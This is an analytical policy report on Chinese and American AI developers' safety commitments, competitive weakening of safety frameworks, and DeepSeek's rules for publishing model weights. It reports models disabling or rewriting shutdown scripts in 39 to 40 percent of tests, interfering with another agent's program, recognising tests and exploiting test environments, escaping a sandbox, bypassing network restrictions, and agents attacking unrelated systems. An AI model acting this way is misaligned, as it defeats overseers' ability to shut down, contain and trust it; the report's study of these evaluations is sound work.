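The clearest case of a Chinese developer holding back a model for safety came in August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws, and that the model was so good at this that the company delayed releasing its weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Inferential Gap knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer explicitly staging a release because of safety concerns.

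Z.ai kept control of access at first. Customers could use GLM-5.3 immediately through Z.ai's own programming services, which used filters and a monitor to check for harmful cyber activity. Z.ai planned to let selected security partners examine the model next, then sell access to other developers, and finally release the weights. Z.ai said the model had found almost 2,500 real vulnerabilities. The company published a ledger recording whether it had disclosed each one, and offered to scan open-source projects for more.

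Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai usually releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic take months. The two-week delay was therefore short by American standards but long for Z.ai, which gave up some of the speed with which it competes.

However, before the tests were complete, the company's blog post gave a date for releasing the weights. Under the Seoul commitments, Z.ai was supposed to decide beforehand which results would stop a release. It seems to have used the tests to improve the safeguards rather than to decide whether to release the weights. Inferential Gap would have preferred no fixed date, so that the evaluations could take as long as necessary.

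Z.ai's leaders had shown interest in severe risks before. Its chief executive and its co-founder Tang Jie each signed an international scientists' statement on AI safety in 2024. In July 2026 Tang told staff that the company planned to spend around 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) on working out how models reach their answers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) had noted that Z.ai was sharing more about how it assessed risks. But the institute's reviewers gave all three Chinese companies they assessed a D or lower, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C or C+. The research spending is only a plan, so the staged release is better evidence that Z.ai has changed its practice.

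### Outside testers

Outside groups have begun to supply some of the results that companies leave out. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek provided no money, free computing or special access, according to *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* in The Straits Times.

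Fangcun tested V4.1 Flash as an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It did better than earlier V4 models in several tests, including ones on blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when a warning appeared that software was about to shut it down, it disabled that software in 39 percent of tests. The rate fell to 2 percent when it was explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. In a separate long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

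The drop from 39 to 2 percent suggests that the model usually accepts a shutdown if asked. That helps careful users, but many users won't think to ask. The model also often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so both figures may be wrong for ordinary use.

Fangcun finished its evaluation on 25 October, eight days after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. In its first week, the model processed about 33.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, more than any other model there. The evaluation came too late to affect the decision to release the model, but it could still inform users and influence the next version. Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that he wanted to draw attention to problems common to all large models, not to single out DeepSeek. He expected the need for independent evaluators to grow as more developers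 entered the field.

Chinese groups rarely publish tests that name Chinese models. In July 2025 CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two DeepSeek models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT has found high risks in its tests but has reported most of the results anonymously. A company can learn from an anonymously reported test how its own model did, but its rivals and customers can't, so the test does little to expose a company that ignores its promises.

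Foreign institutes can test the models too, particularly when they can download the weights. In August 2026 Moonshot's K3 escaped an isolated test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute, according to a Reuters report in Hong Kong's The Standard. Moonshot did not respond when Reuters asked about it.

### What Chinese law requires

Chinese companies also have binding duties, some stricter than anything in the Seoul text. Since 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public has had to register it. Concordia AI describes the process as similar to licensing. The company tests the model on a bank of questions, regulators get access before launch to check its performance, and provincial and national authorities must both approve it. By the end of 2024, they had registered 302 systems. In Britain, by contrast, most of the companies that had volunteered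 for testing gave access late.

Chinese regulators can also delay a launch. In 2023, companies held back their chatbots for months while the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, finished its rules.

But the registration questions mostly concern other dangers: political content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial violations. The rules also apply only to services for the public, as Inferential Gap points out. They do not cover a model that a company uses internally or weights that it uploads to a platform such as Hugging Face. A developer could therefore publish a model's weights without approval, even if it needs approval for a chatbot that uses the same model.

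China's official guidance on severe risks has become more detailed. A cybersecurity standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration has issued three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework.

- **September 2024:** The first version warned that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.
- **September 2025:** Version 2.0 added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that it also dealt much more fully with open-source models.
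- **September 2026:** Version 3.0 describes models that take permissions or resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and hide their capabilities.

These are very similar to the risks that worry American laboratories, but the framework is only guidance. SemiAnalysis found that it creates no mandatory duties linked to what a model can do.

AI agents may be the first systems to face binding rules. In May 2026 three Chinese government bodies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk and calls on developers to improve their ability to detect, block and reverse improper behaviour. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that the standard would be the first of its kind in the world. It would apply even to companies that have signed no commitments, including later entrants to the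 market.

The closest Chinese equivalent to a Seoul safety framework comes from outside the leading companies. In July 2025 Concordia AI and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which sets out a process for monitoring and managing severe risks. In a companion study they evaluated more than 20 models in seven areas of risk, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. Shanghai AI Laboratory used evaluation software from the UK's institute. Its researchers warned that AI systems, including DeepSeek's V3 and R1, might copy themselves to other machines without human oversight. This shows that Chinese institutions have the expertise to write and apply such a framework, so companies without one have little reason to cite a lack of expertise.

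China has no national institute that does this work routinely. It launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as its counterpart to the British and American institutes. But in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that the association mainly represented China abroad and did not seem set up to test frontier models.

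### Convergence or a parallel system?

Singer reads the Chinese commitments as a step towards a shared international norm. He argues that China often launches a domestic version of an idea before joining an international one, because Chinese policies need Chinese roots to be seen as legitimate. In 2023, for example, China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley declaration. On this view, Chinese companies would sign their own text first and the Seoul text later.

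That has mostly not happened. Only MiniMax and 01.AI have joined the Seoul list since he wrote. He also expected AIIA pledges to lead to regulation, and that prediction has more support because China is now drafting a mandatory standard, though only for agents.

Chinese safety research has moved closer to Western work. Concordia AI counted about seven Chinese papers a month on frontier safety in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024. By mid-2026 the figure was 50 to 60 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, which describes the papers as close analogues of Western ones. This is good evidence that Chinese and Western researchers share many concerns. It is weaker evidence about the companies, because university laboratories accounted for most of the growth in research groups in 2024.

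The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) disputes Singer's consensus. It argues that the Communist Party's political goals limit what Chinese companies and scientists can do, and that some of what the Chinese state calls safety is "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". For example, a model can pass the registration tests partly by refusing to discuss politics, which most Western signatories would call censorship. But this objection concerns what China adds to the idea of safety, and a government that censors chatbots can also want to keep AI from helping with biological weapons.

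On present evidence, the two sides agree much more about the dangers than about what a company owes the public. Seoul signatories promise to publish their limits and to stop if they cannot stay within them, while Chinese developers answer mainly to regulators, largely in private and mostly about content. Even the three Chinese companies that signed both texts have behaved more like other Chinese developers, which suggests that persuading DeepSeek or Alibaba to sign the Seoul commitments would not be enough to change what they publish.

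Z.ai's delay is the main exception, and it came when the company was worried about its model's abilities. Inferential Gap expects the delay to put pressure on other Chinese developers that reach the same level. The government could apply pressure more directly. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that published safety policies would fit the Communist Party's stated aims for AI, and that Chinese regulators already have the means to require them.

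## Does competition from newcomers weaken the first signatories' promises?

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it could not make a model safe enough. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, reports that Anthropic published the first company safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and that eleven other companies later adopted similar ones. Anthropic justified the change by pointing to what other developers might do. If leading companies promise less because of their competitors, a newcomer can weaken the Seoul commitments without signing them.

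### How Anthropic's promise came to depend on rivals

Anthropic's original policy set out the safeguards needed at each level of capability. The company wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety work fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

The promise had an exception from the start. The 2023 version said Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic made the exception much broader, allowing itself to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would also press the American government to regulate. Holden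 Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily believe Anthropic had committed to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals fell short. Under the 2026 version of its policy, v3.0, it begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Whatever others do, it will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop a state from stealing model weights, are now only recommendations for the whole industry.

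Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out three situations in which competitors' behaviour determines what it must do.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
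| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A model is "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Both promises to delay apply only to highly capable models.

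Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the table omits the most likely case, in which Anthropic has no significant lead and a strong competitor is less careful. He presumes that Anthropic would go ahead in that case as long as it considered its own safeguards sufficiently better.

In that case, Anthropic mainly has to explain itself. If it believes the industry is creating high risk but continues development partly because its own models add little to that risk, its next risk report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors. The report must also describe any benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. The policy doesn't require Anthropic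 to pause, though an April update clarified that it may still choose to (Anthropic, 2026).

A single newcomer could cancel either of Anthropic's promises to delay. Anthropic would no longer have a significant lead if the newcomer were close behind, or strong evidence that every competitor is careful if the newcomer could not show that it was. If each competitor with a highly capable model independently had an 80 percent chance of making a convincing case for its safety, the chance that all of them would do so would be 51 percent with three competitors and 11 percent with ten. Anthropic also has to see the evidence, and Chinese developers publish so few test results that even a careful one might not count as careful.

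The Seoul commitments make no exception for signatories whose rivals are careless. But they let signatories revise their approach if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic did both. One of the first signatories has therefore made the strongest Seoul promise conditional, apparently without a clear breach.

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to v3.0 of Anthropic's policy but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. But they worry that other companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without publishing more in return. The Seoul hosts expected other firms to copy the leaders' practices, and firms can just as easily copy a weaker promise.

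### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated on 15 April 2025, has a more specific clause. OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area it sets a "High" and a "Critical" level. If another frontier developer develops or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and then meet three conditions:

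- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to back this up.

OpenAI described the clause slightly more narrowly in its announcement, mentioning only a rival that "releases" such a system. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

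A rival's release makes two of these seemingly strict conditions easier to meet. Once attackers can use the rival's model, weaker safeguards at OpenAI add less to the overall risk. If the rival has released open weights, users can remove the model's safeguards, so almost any filter at OpenAI would be more protective. The clause would therefore give OpenAI the most freedom after an open-weight release by a company like DeepSeek.

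Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even without this clause. When OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from comparable models that other companies already offer. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce when this has affected a decision.

In the same document, written three months after R1, OpenAI notes "a growing number of labs producing frontier AI models". It evidently had newcomers in mind, but it gives their number as a reason to share safety methods, not to relax safeguards. The clause may change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

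Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* raises the same problem. Version 3.1, dated April 2026 (*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*), says that some of its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Google DeepMind (2025) made a similar point in February 2025, when it called security a collective-action problem. These passages do not say that Google DeepMind could lower its safeguards in response to a rival, or what the rival would have to do first. They support common standards, though a company could later use the same reasoning to defend a weaker policy.

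### A plan to slow down together

Companies that fear falling behind could agree to slow down at the same time. Amodei (2026) proposed this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had become convinced that AI was advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors. He also cited a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, including systems at Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

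His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company lets outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
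3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI head Sam Altman, xAI head Elon Musk and Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis supported the proposal. Altman also promised to admit independent evaluators, the only concrete commitment Alberto reports from the three. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

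At the same time, Amodei wanted tighter restrictions on Chinese developers. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asked policymakers to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on smuggling and prevent unauthorised distillation. He argued that democracies should keep a lead "as large as possible".

The capability lag explains why Amodei combined the two demands. Suppose the American leaders are 12 months from a critical level of capability and Chinese developers are 6.5 months behind them. If the leaders halve their speed, they reach that level after 24 months, while Chinese developers moving at an unchanged speed reach it first, after 18.5 months. The leaders can delay by at most 6.5 months without losing their lead, but Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two". To delay that long and stay ahead, they need Chinese developers to slow down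 too, either by agreement or because restrictions force them to. The limit is less strict if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models, because slowing the leaders would then slow their followers too.

### The Chinese replies

On 14 September China Daily called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. It compared the plan to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" (The Straits Times, *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*). The editorial accused the companies of wanting to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). The Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said "fearmongering, confrontation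 and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance.

The complaint about the club is partly fair. Any frontier company could admit evaluators, but Amodei invites only companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and speed. Chinese developers would have no say in those standards and would face tighter limits on chips. China's government could negotiate later, but only after the American companies had set their terms.

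The accusation about motives is harder to support, because Chinese officials worry about the same dangers. Version 3.0 of China's safety framework, released on the day of the editorial, notes a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement" and calls for vigilance about the speed of development. Two weeks earlier, a senior official at the internet regulator warned about frontier models escaping test environments and attacking real systems, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Amodei's concern may be genuine even though his plan would also help his company.

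A DeepSeek engineer who had worked on the V4.1 models did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit, which cited Nikkei Asia. This objection is commercial, and someone who accepts all of Amodei's warnings could still raise it. DeepSeek's customers can run its models themselves, and an agreement among companies that sell access to closed models might leave those customers with fewer and more expensive choices. But the engineer was one employee, and we can't infer from his opinion what DeepSeek would accept if invited to join the agreement.

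NDTV Profit also took the release of 16 Chinese models in one month as a sign that Chinese firms had little interest in slowing down. This is weak evidence because developers had probably trained many of those models before Amodei published his essay.

### Newcomers or existing rivals?

Newcomers probably did not start the weakening of these promises. Anthropic included an exception for reckless rivals in its policy in 2023 and broadened it three months before DeepSeek released R1. Newcomers could have influenced OpenAI's clause, which came three months after R1, and version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which came thirteen months after R1.

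Competition among American companies would have been enough to make Anthropic's promise ineffective. At the end of 2025, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were close together at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, ahead of every Chinese developer. Even if every Chinese developer had shut down in February 2026, Anthropic would not have had a significant lead. City AM's headline was *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*.

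Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change and mentioned no newcomer in any of them. First, its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous, because its models passed the quick biology tests but this did not prove they were dangerous. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company could not provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic also wrote in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic has an interest in presenting its decision well, but it had little reason to hide concern about Chinese competitors, since it publicly accused three of them of copying its models in the same month.

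Newcomers may still have weakened the promise indirectly. Anthropic says policymakers now put AI competitiveness and economic growth first. If the American government avoids regulation partly because it fears losing to China, Chinese progress makes it less likely that all American companies will have to take the same precautions. Each company then has more reason to make its promises conditional. Trump's reply to Amodei fits this explanation, but it does not show how much Chinese developers caused the shift in policy.

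### Pauses despite competition

OpenAI paused some of its work in 2026 although its rivals were close. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement-learning training aimed at deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said teams could not proceed until their training runs met the new requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

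On 20 September a model in training got round OpenAI's network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledged that the company's new safety requirements slow its releases.

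These pauses are evidence that a promise can influence a company that faces competition. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI thought its Astra model might have reached that level in cybersecurity, it stopped much of the related work. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to prepare for similar developments outside OpenAI, but the company didn't use the carelessness of others as a reason to continue.

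But the pauses were short. The two whose length is known add up to 25 days, about an eighth of the Chinese lag. OpenAI could pause without falling far behind, and by November a newer Astra model was one of the two leaders. OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to stop, since its agents had already attacked another company. Anthropic's revised policy addresses a harder case that no leading developer has yet faced, in which a company would have to hold back for many months while a less careful rival overtook it.

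### Evidence that could settle the cause

If newcomers are the main reason companies relax their safeguards, the first changes would likely come in areas where open-weight models are strongest, such as cyberattacks. Rivalry among American companies, if that is the main reason, would likely weaken safeguards even in areas where Chinese models are far behind. OpenAI's clause applies to one area at a time, so seeing where the company used it would help distinguish the two explanations.

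The companies' own documents could provide more direct evidence. OpenAI has to publicly acknowledge any use of its clause and share information showing that it is still more careful than the other developer. Anthropic has to discuss relevant competitors whenever it justifies continuing on the grounds that it adds little risk. If the companies cite models from DeepSeek or Moonshot, newcomers are having an effect, but if they cite only Google, xAI or each other, the older rivalry is enough to explain the change.

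An agreement among the American companies would better test whether newcomers weaken the promises, because it would remove much of the pressure the companies put on one another. If they kept to common limits while Chinese models were seven months behind but abandoned those limits when the gap closed, newcomers would be the likely cause. If they could not agree even with that lead, the problem would lie mainly among the first signatories.

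## What is a developer's promise worth once its model can be downloaded?

If a customer gets dangerous help from a hosted model, the developer can add a filter the same day and close the customer's account. DeepSeek can do this on its website and through its API, which lets other programs use its hosted models. It cannot do this for weights that people have already downloaded, so DeepSeek has to act on any promise about those weights before releasing them.

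### What a download leaves behind

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and these refusals are part of the weights. When developers host a model, they also run filters that block harmful requests and answers, and monitors that look for abusive customers. These guardrails are separate software on the developer's servers, so they don't come with the weights. Anyone who has the weights can also retrain the model to drop its refusals. *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article in the newsletter Transformer on the release of V3.2 in December 2025, called such protections trivial to remove and said misuse of open-weight models was more or less impossible to prevent with the techniques of the time.

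A developer can't recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Transformer cites Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator found after its release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate widely. Suppose 10,000 people download a model before its developer discovers a serious flaw, and 99 percent of them switch to a corrected version. A hundred people still have the flawed version, and those who want to exploit the flaw are the most likely to keep it.

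People who have made no promises can also modify the model and offer it to others. DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify, host and sell a model with almost no conditions. Suppose a start-up retrains a DeepSeek model to answer every request and sells access to it. The start-up has signed no commitments, and it isn't a frontier developer, because it only adapted someone else's model. DeepSeek may have kept every promise it made about the version it released. In that case, nobody has a duty to stop the harm under a norm addressed to developers.

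Publishing weights affects each of the main duties in the Seoul commitments differently.

| Duty | While the developer hosts the model | After it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks throughout the model's life | It can see how customers use the model | It cannot see most uses or modified versions |
| Keep risks below a threshold | It can tighten filters or withdraw the model | It can offer a safer version, which users may ignore |
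| Protect unreleased weights | The duty applies | The duty ends |
| Do not deploy if the risk is intolerable | It can reverse a wrong decision | It cannot reverse a wrong decision |

A developer's promises to test its models and withhold dangerous ones matter more when it releases the weights openly, because it cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

### Testing a DeepSeek model with and without guardrails

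Testing a model with and without its guardrails can show how much its safety depends on them. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (November 2026) does this. DeepSeek commissioned the assessment for a fee agreed in advance that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and says that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. A paid evaluator may still hope for more work from the same client, but these terms remove the most obvious ways for the client to influence the result.

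Concordia AI tested V4 Pro 0813 through an API, so it could see the model's answers but not its inner workings. It compared the model with its predecessor, V4 Pro 0424, and with three competitors: Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Risk area | What Concordia AI found |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model helps users find and exploit software flaws, but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
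| Biology | It beats human baselines on some tests and may help with certain tasks that have both harmless and harmful uses, such as solving problems in laboratory work |
| Chemistry | It has substantial knowledge, but is behind the strongest models tested on difficult reasoning and hazardous compounds |
| Harmful manipulation | Its attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's. It avoids harmful persuasion much more often than its predecessor, but clearly less often than the other models |
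| Loss of control | It has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over long periods |

In all five areas, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models. The main misuse concerns were cyberattacks and biology.

Despite its weaker capabilities, the model was still unsafe to release without protection. When attackers tried to get round its safeguards and adapted to its responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance to attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. If both ranges describe the same tests, guardrails made up for less than half of the fall in at least one area, because the smallest gain is less than half of the smallest fall.

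Concordia AI also tested whether the model would let someone turn it off. The model rewrote the shutdown script to keep itself running in 40 percent of relevant cases without guardrails and 12 percent with them. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the model without guardrails, unless they add their own.

However, the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, particularly in the shutdown tests. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or might act out the scenario the test seems to call for, so its true rate could be higher or lower than 40 percent. Fangcun's separate tests of another DeepSeek model produced a similar rate, 39 percent, but had the same problem. The difference between 40 and 12 percent is probably more reliable than either number, since the model presumably recognised the test about as often with guardrails as without them. Concordia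 AI also saw the model sometimes search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment, which could make it look more capable than it is.

Another limitation, which matters especially for open weights, is that testers who can only send requests to a model cannot retrain it. The results without guardrails describe the model as DeepSeek made it, but a determined attacker with the weights could retrain it to be less safe.

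The assessment is still a clear change in practice for DeepSeek, which had released V3.2 a year earlier without publishing any safety tests. The assessment covers cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control, filling the gap that SemiAnalysis had found in October, though only for this model. But it probably came too late to affect the release. If 0813 stands for 13 August, as it appears to, Concordia AI published its findings about fifteen weeks later.

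### DeepSeek's policy on releasing weights

A week after the assessment, on 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy for managing severe risks. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, but the policy has most of the parts of the safety framework that signatories promised to publish. According to National Business Daily's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026), DeepSeek describes the policy as an internal framework. Outsiders can compare the company's behaviour with the policy but have no right to enforce it.

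DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Ifeng Tech's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports that DeepSeek will test what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the protective measures work. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, illustrates the difference between ability and tendency with the example of deception. A model that can deceive people but rarely does so presents a different risk from one that often does.

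ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that hosting a model and publishing its weights require separate approvals. DeepSeek assigns each model to one of three tiers, L1 to L3, by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with the leading closed models.

| Tier | The model's capability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing its weights |
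|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Publication only if the red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin, with approval by the same committee |

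A red line is the level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. DeepSeek sets the tier separately for each risk area, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). A model with mediocre overall results could therefore face the strictest conditions if it were exceptionally good at biology.

Before it publishes any weights, DeepSeek also has to test the model without guardrails. ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* lists this requirement only for L2, but Liu, TechNode and ChinaTechNews report that it applies to every model DeepSeek considers publishing. This is the policy's most direct response to the problem of downloads. If Concordia AI's shutdown figures came from DeepSeek's own tests, DeepSeek would have to use the 40 percent rate, not the 12 percent rate, to decide whether to publish the weights.

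The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, security, legal, policy, model development, product and operations, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also promises to keep the teams that evaluate a model organisationally independent of the teams that release it. But product and operations staff, who presumably want new models released, can sit on the committee that approves a release.

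Ifeng Tech reports that DeepSeek's policy allows it to postpone publication, replace the model with another version or remove the dangerous capability if the remaining risk is too high. This makes the Chinese AI Safety Commitments somewhat more specific, since DeepSeek had promised only "appropriate safety measures" for open-source projects in them. The policy also ties test results to a decision, which is the part of the Seoul text that the Chinese commitments left out.

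### How much does the safety margin promise?

Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) defines the safety margin as the gap between the risk that remains after protective measures and the limit that the company considers unacceptable. A margin is reassuring only if it is larger than the likely error in the risk estimate. Suppose DeepSeek sets the limit at 10 on some scale of risk and estimates the remaining risk at 7, a margin of 3. If the estimate could be wrong by 4, the true risk might be as high as 11, which is above the limit.

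Outsiders may not be able to check this margin, which DeepSeek has to record only internally. ChinaTechNews reports that the company sets no fixed numerical limits and does not commit to publishing the full analysis. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, DeepSeek says it bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. That is reasonable in a young field where nobody knows exactly how much help with biology is too much. But two careful committees could reach opposite decisions about the same model, and a committee under commercial pressure could find a margin where a more cautious one would not.

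DeepSeek promises one kind of public disclosure, which is to state in the model card, a document that describes a new model, which risks it assessed and why it published the model. A reader could learn, for example, that DeepSeek had considered biological risk without learning how close the model came to the red line.

DeepSeek may also rarely have to apply the strictest tier, L3. As long as Chinese models trail American ones, a DeepSeek model would normally have to be unusually strong in one dangerous area to reach it. For most releases, the distinction that matters is between L1 and L2.

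### The least cautious publisher sets the bar

The boundary between L1 and L2 depends on what other companies publish. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50 on a test of one risk area and the best closed model scores 70. A DeepSeek model that scores 55 falls into L2, so DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis and get the committee's approval before it publishes the weights. If a rival then publishes the weights of a model that scores 60, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the analysis or the approval, even though it hasn't changed.

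| Situation | Best open model | Best closed model | DeepSeek's model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival's release | 50 | 70 | 55 | L2 |
| After the rival publishes a stronger model | 60 | 70 | 55 | L1 |
| DeepSeek builds a stronger model instead | 50 | 70 | 72 | L3 |
| A closed developer then improves | 50 | 80 | 72 | L2 |

Suppose also that models become able to cause severe harm at 53 points. DeepSeek's model is over that level both before and after the rival's release, but the company must compare it with a red line only before the release. The standard assessment and the test without guardrails might still reveal the danger, but the policy doesn't guarantee that the ethics committee will consider it.

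The rule would work much better if every open-weight developer used it. Any company exceeding the best open model would have to do the extra review, so each new level of capability would be reviewed at least once. But a single developer that skips the review removes the requirement for all the others, up to the level of its own model. This makes the weakest-link problem worse, because the least careful developer also lowers the standard that careful developers set for themselves.

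Withholding a capability that is already available prevents little harm. An attacker who can download a model that scores 60 gains almost nothing from one that scores 55. If DeepSeek withheld its model, it would lose users to the rival without making anyone much safer. This is a good argument for the boundary between L1 and L2, and someone who analyzed DeepSeek's model on its own would miss it.

But two models with similar capability scores can be good at different things, and the weaker one may be easier to run or much cheaper, as V4-Pro was in AISI's simulated network attack. The rival might also have trained its model to refuse dangerous requests more reliably. DeepSeek's model would then look less dangerous on capability scores alone, even if it was easier to misuse.

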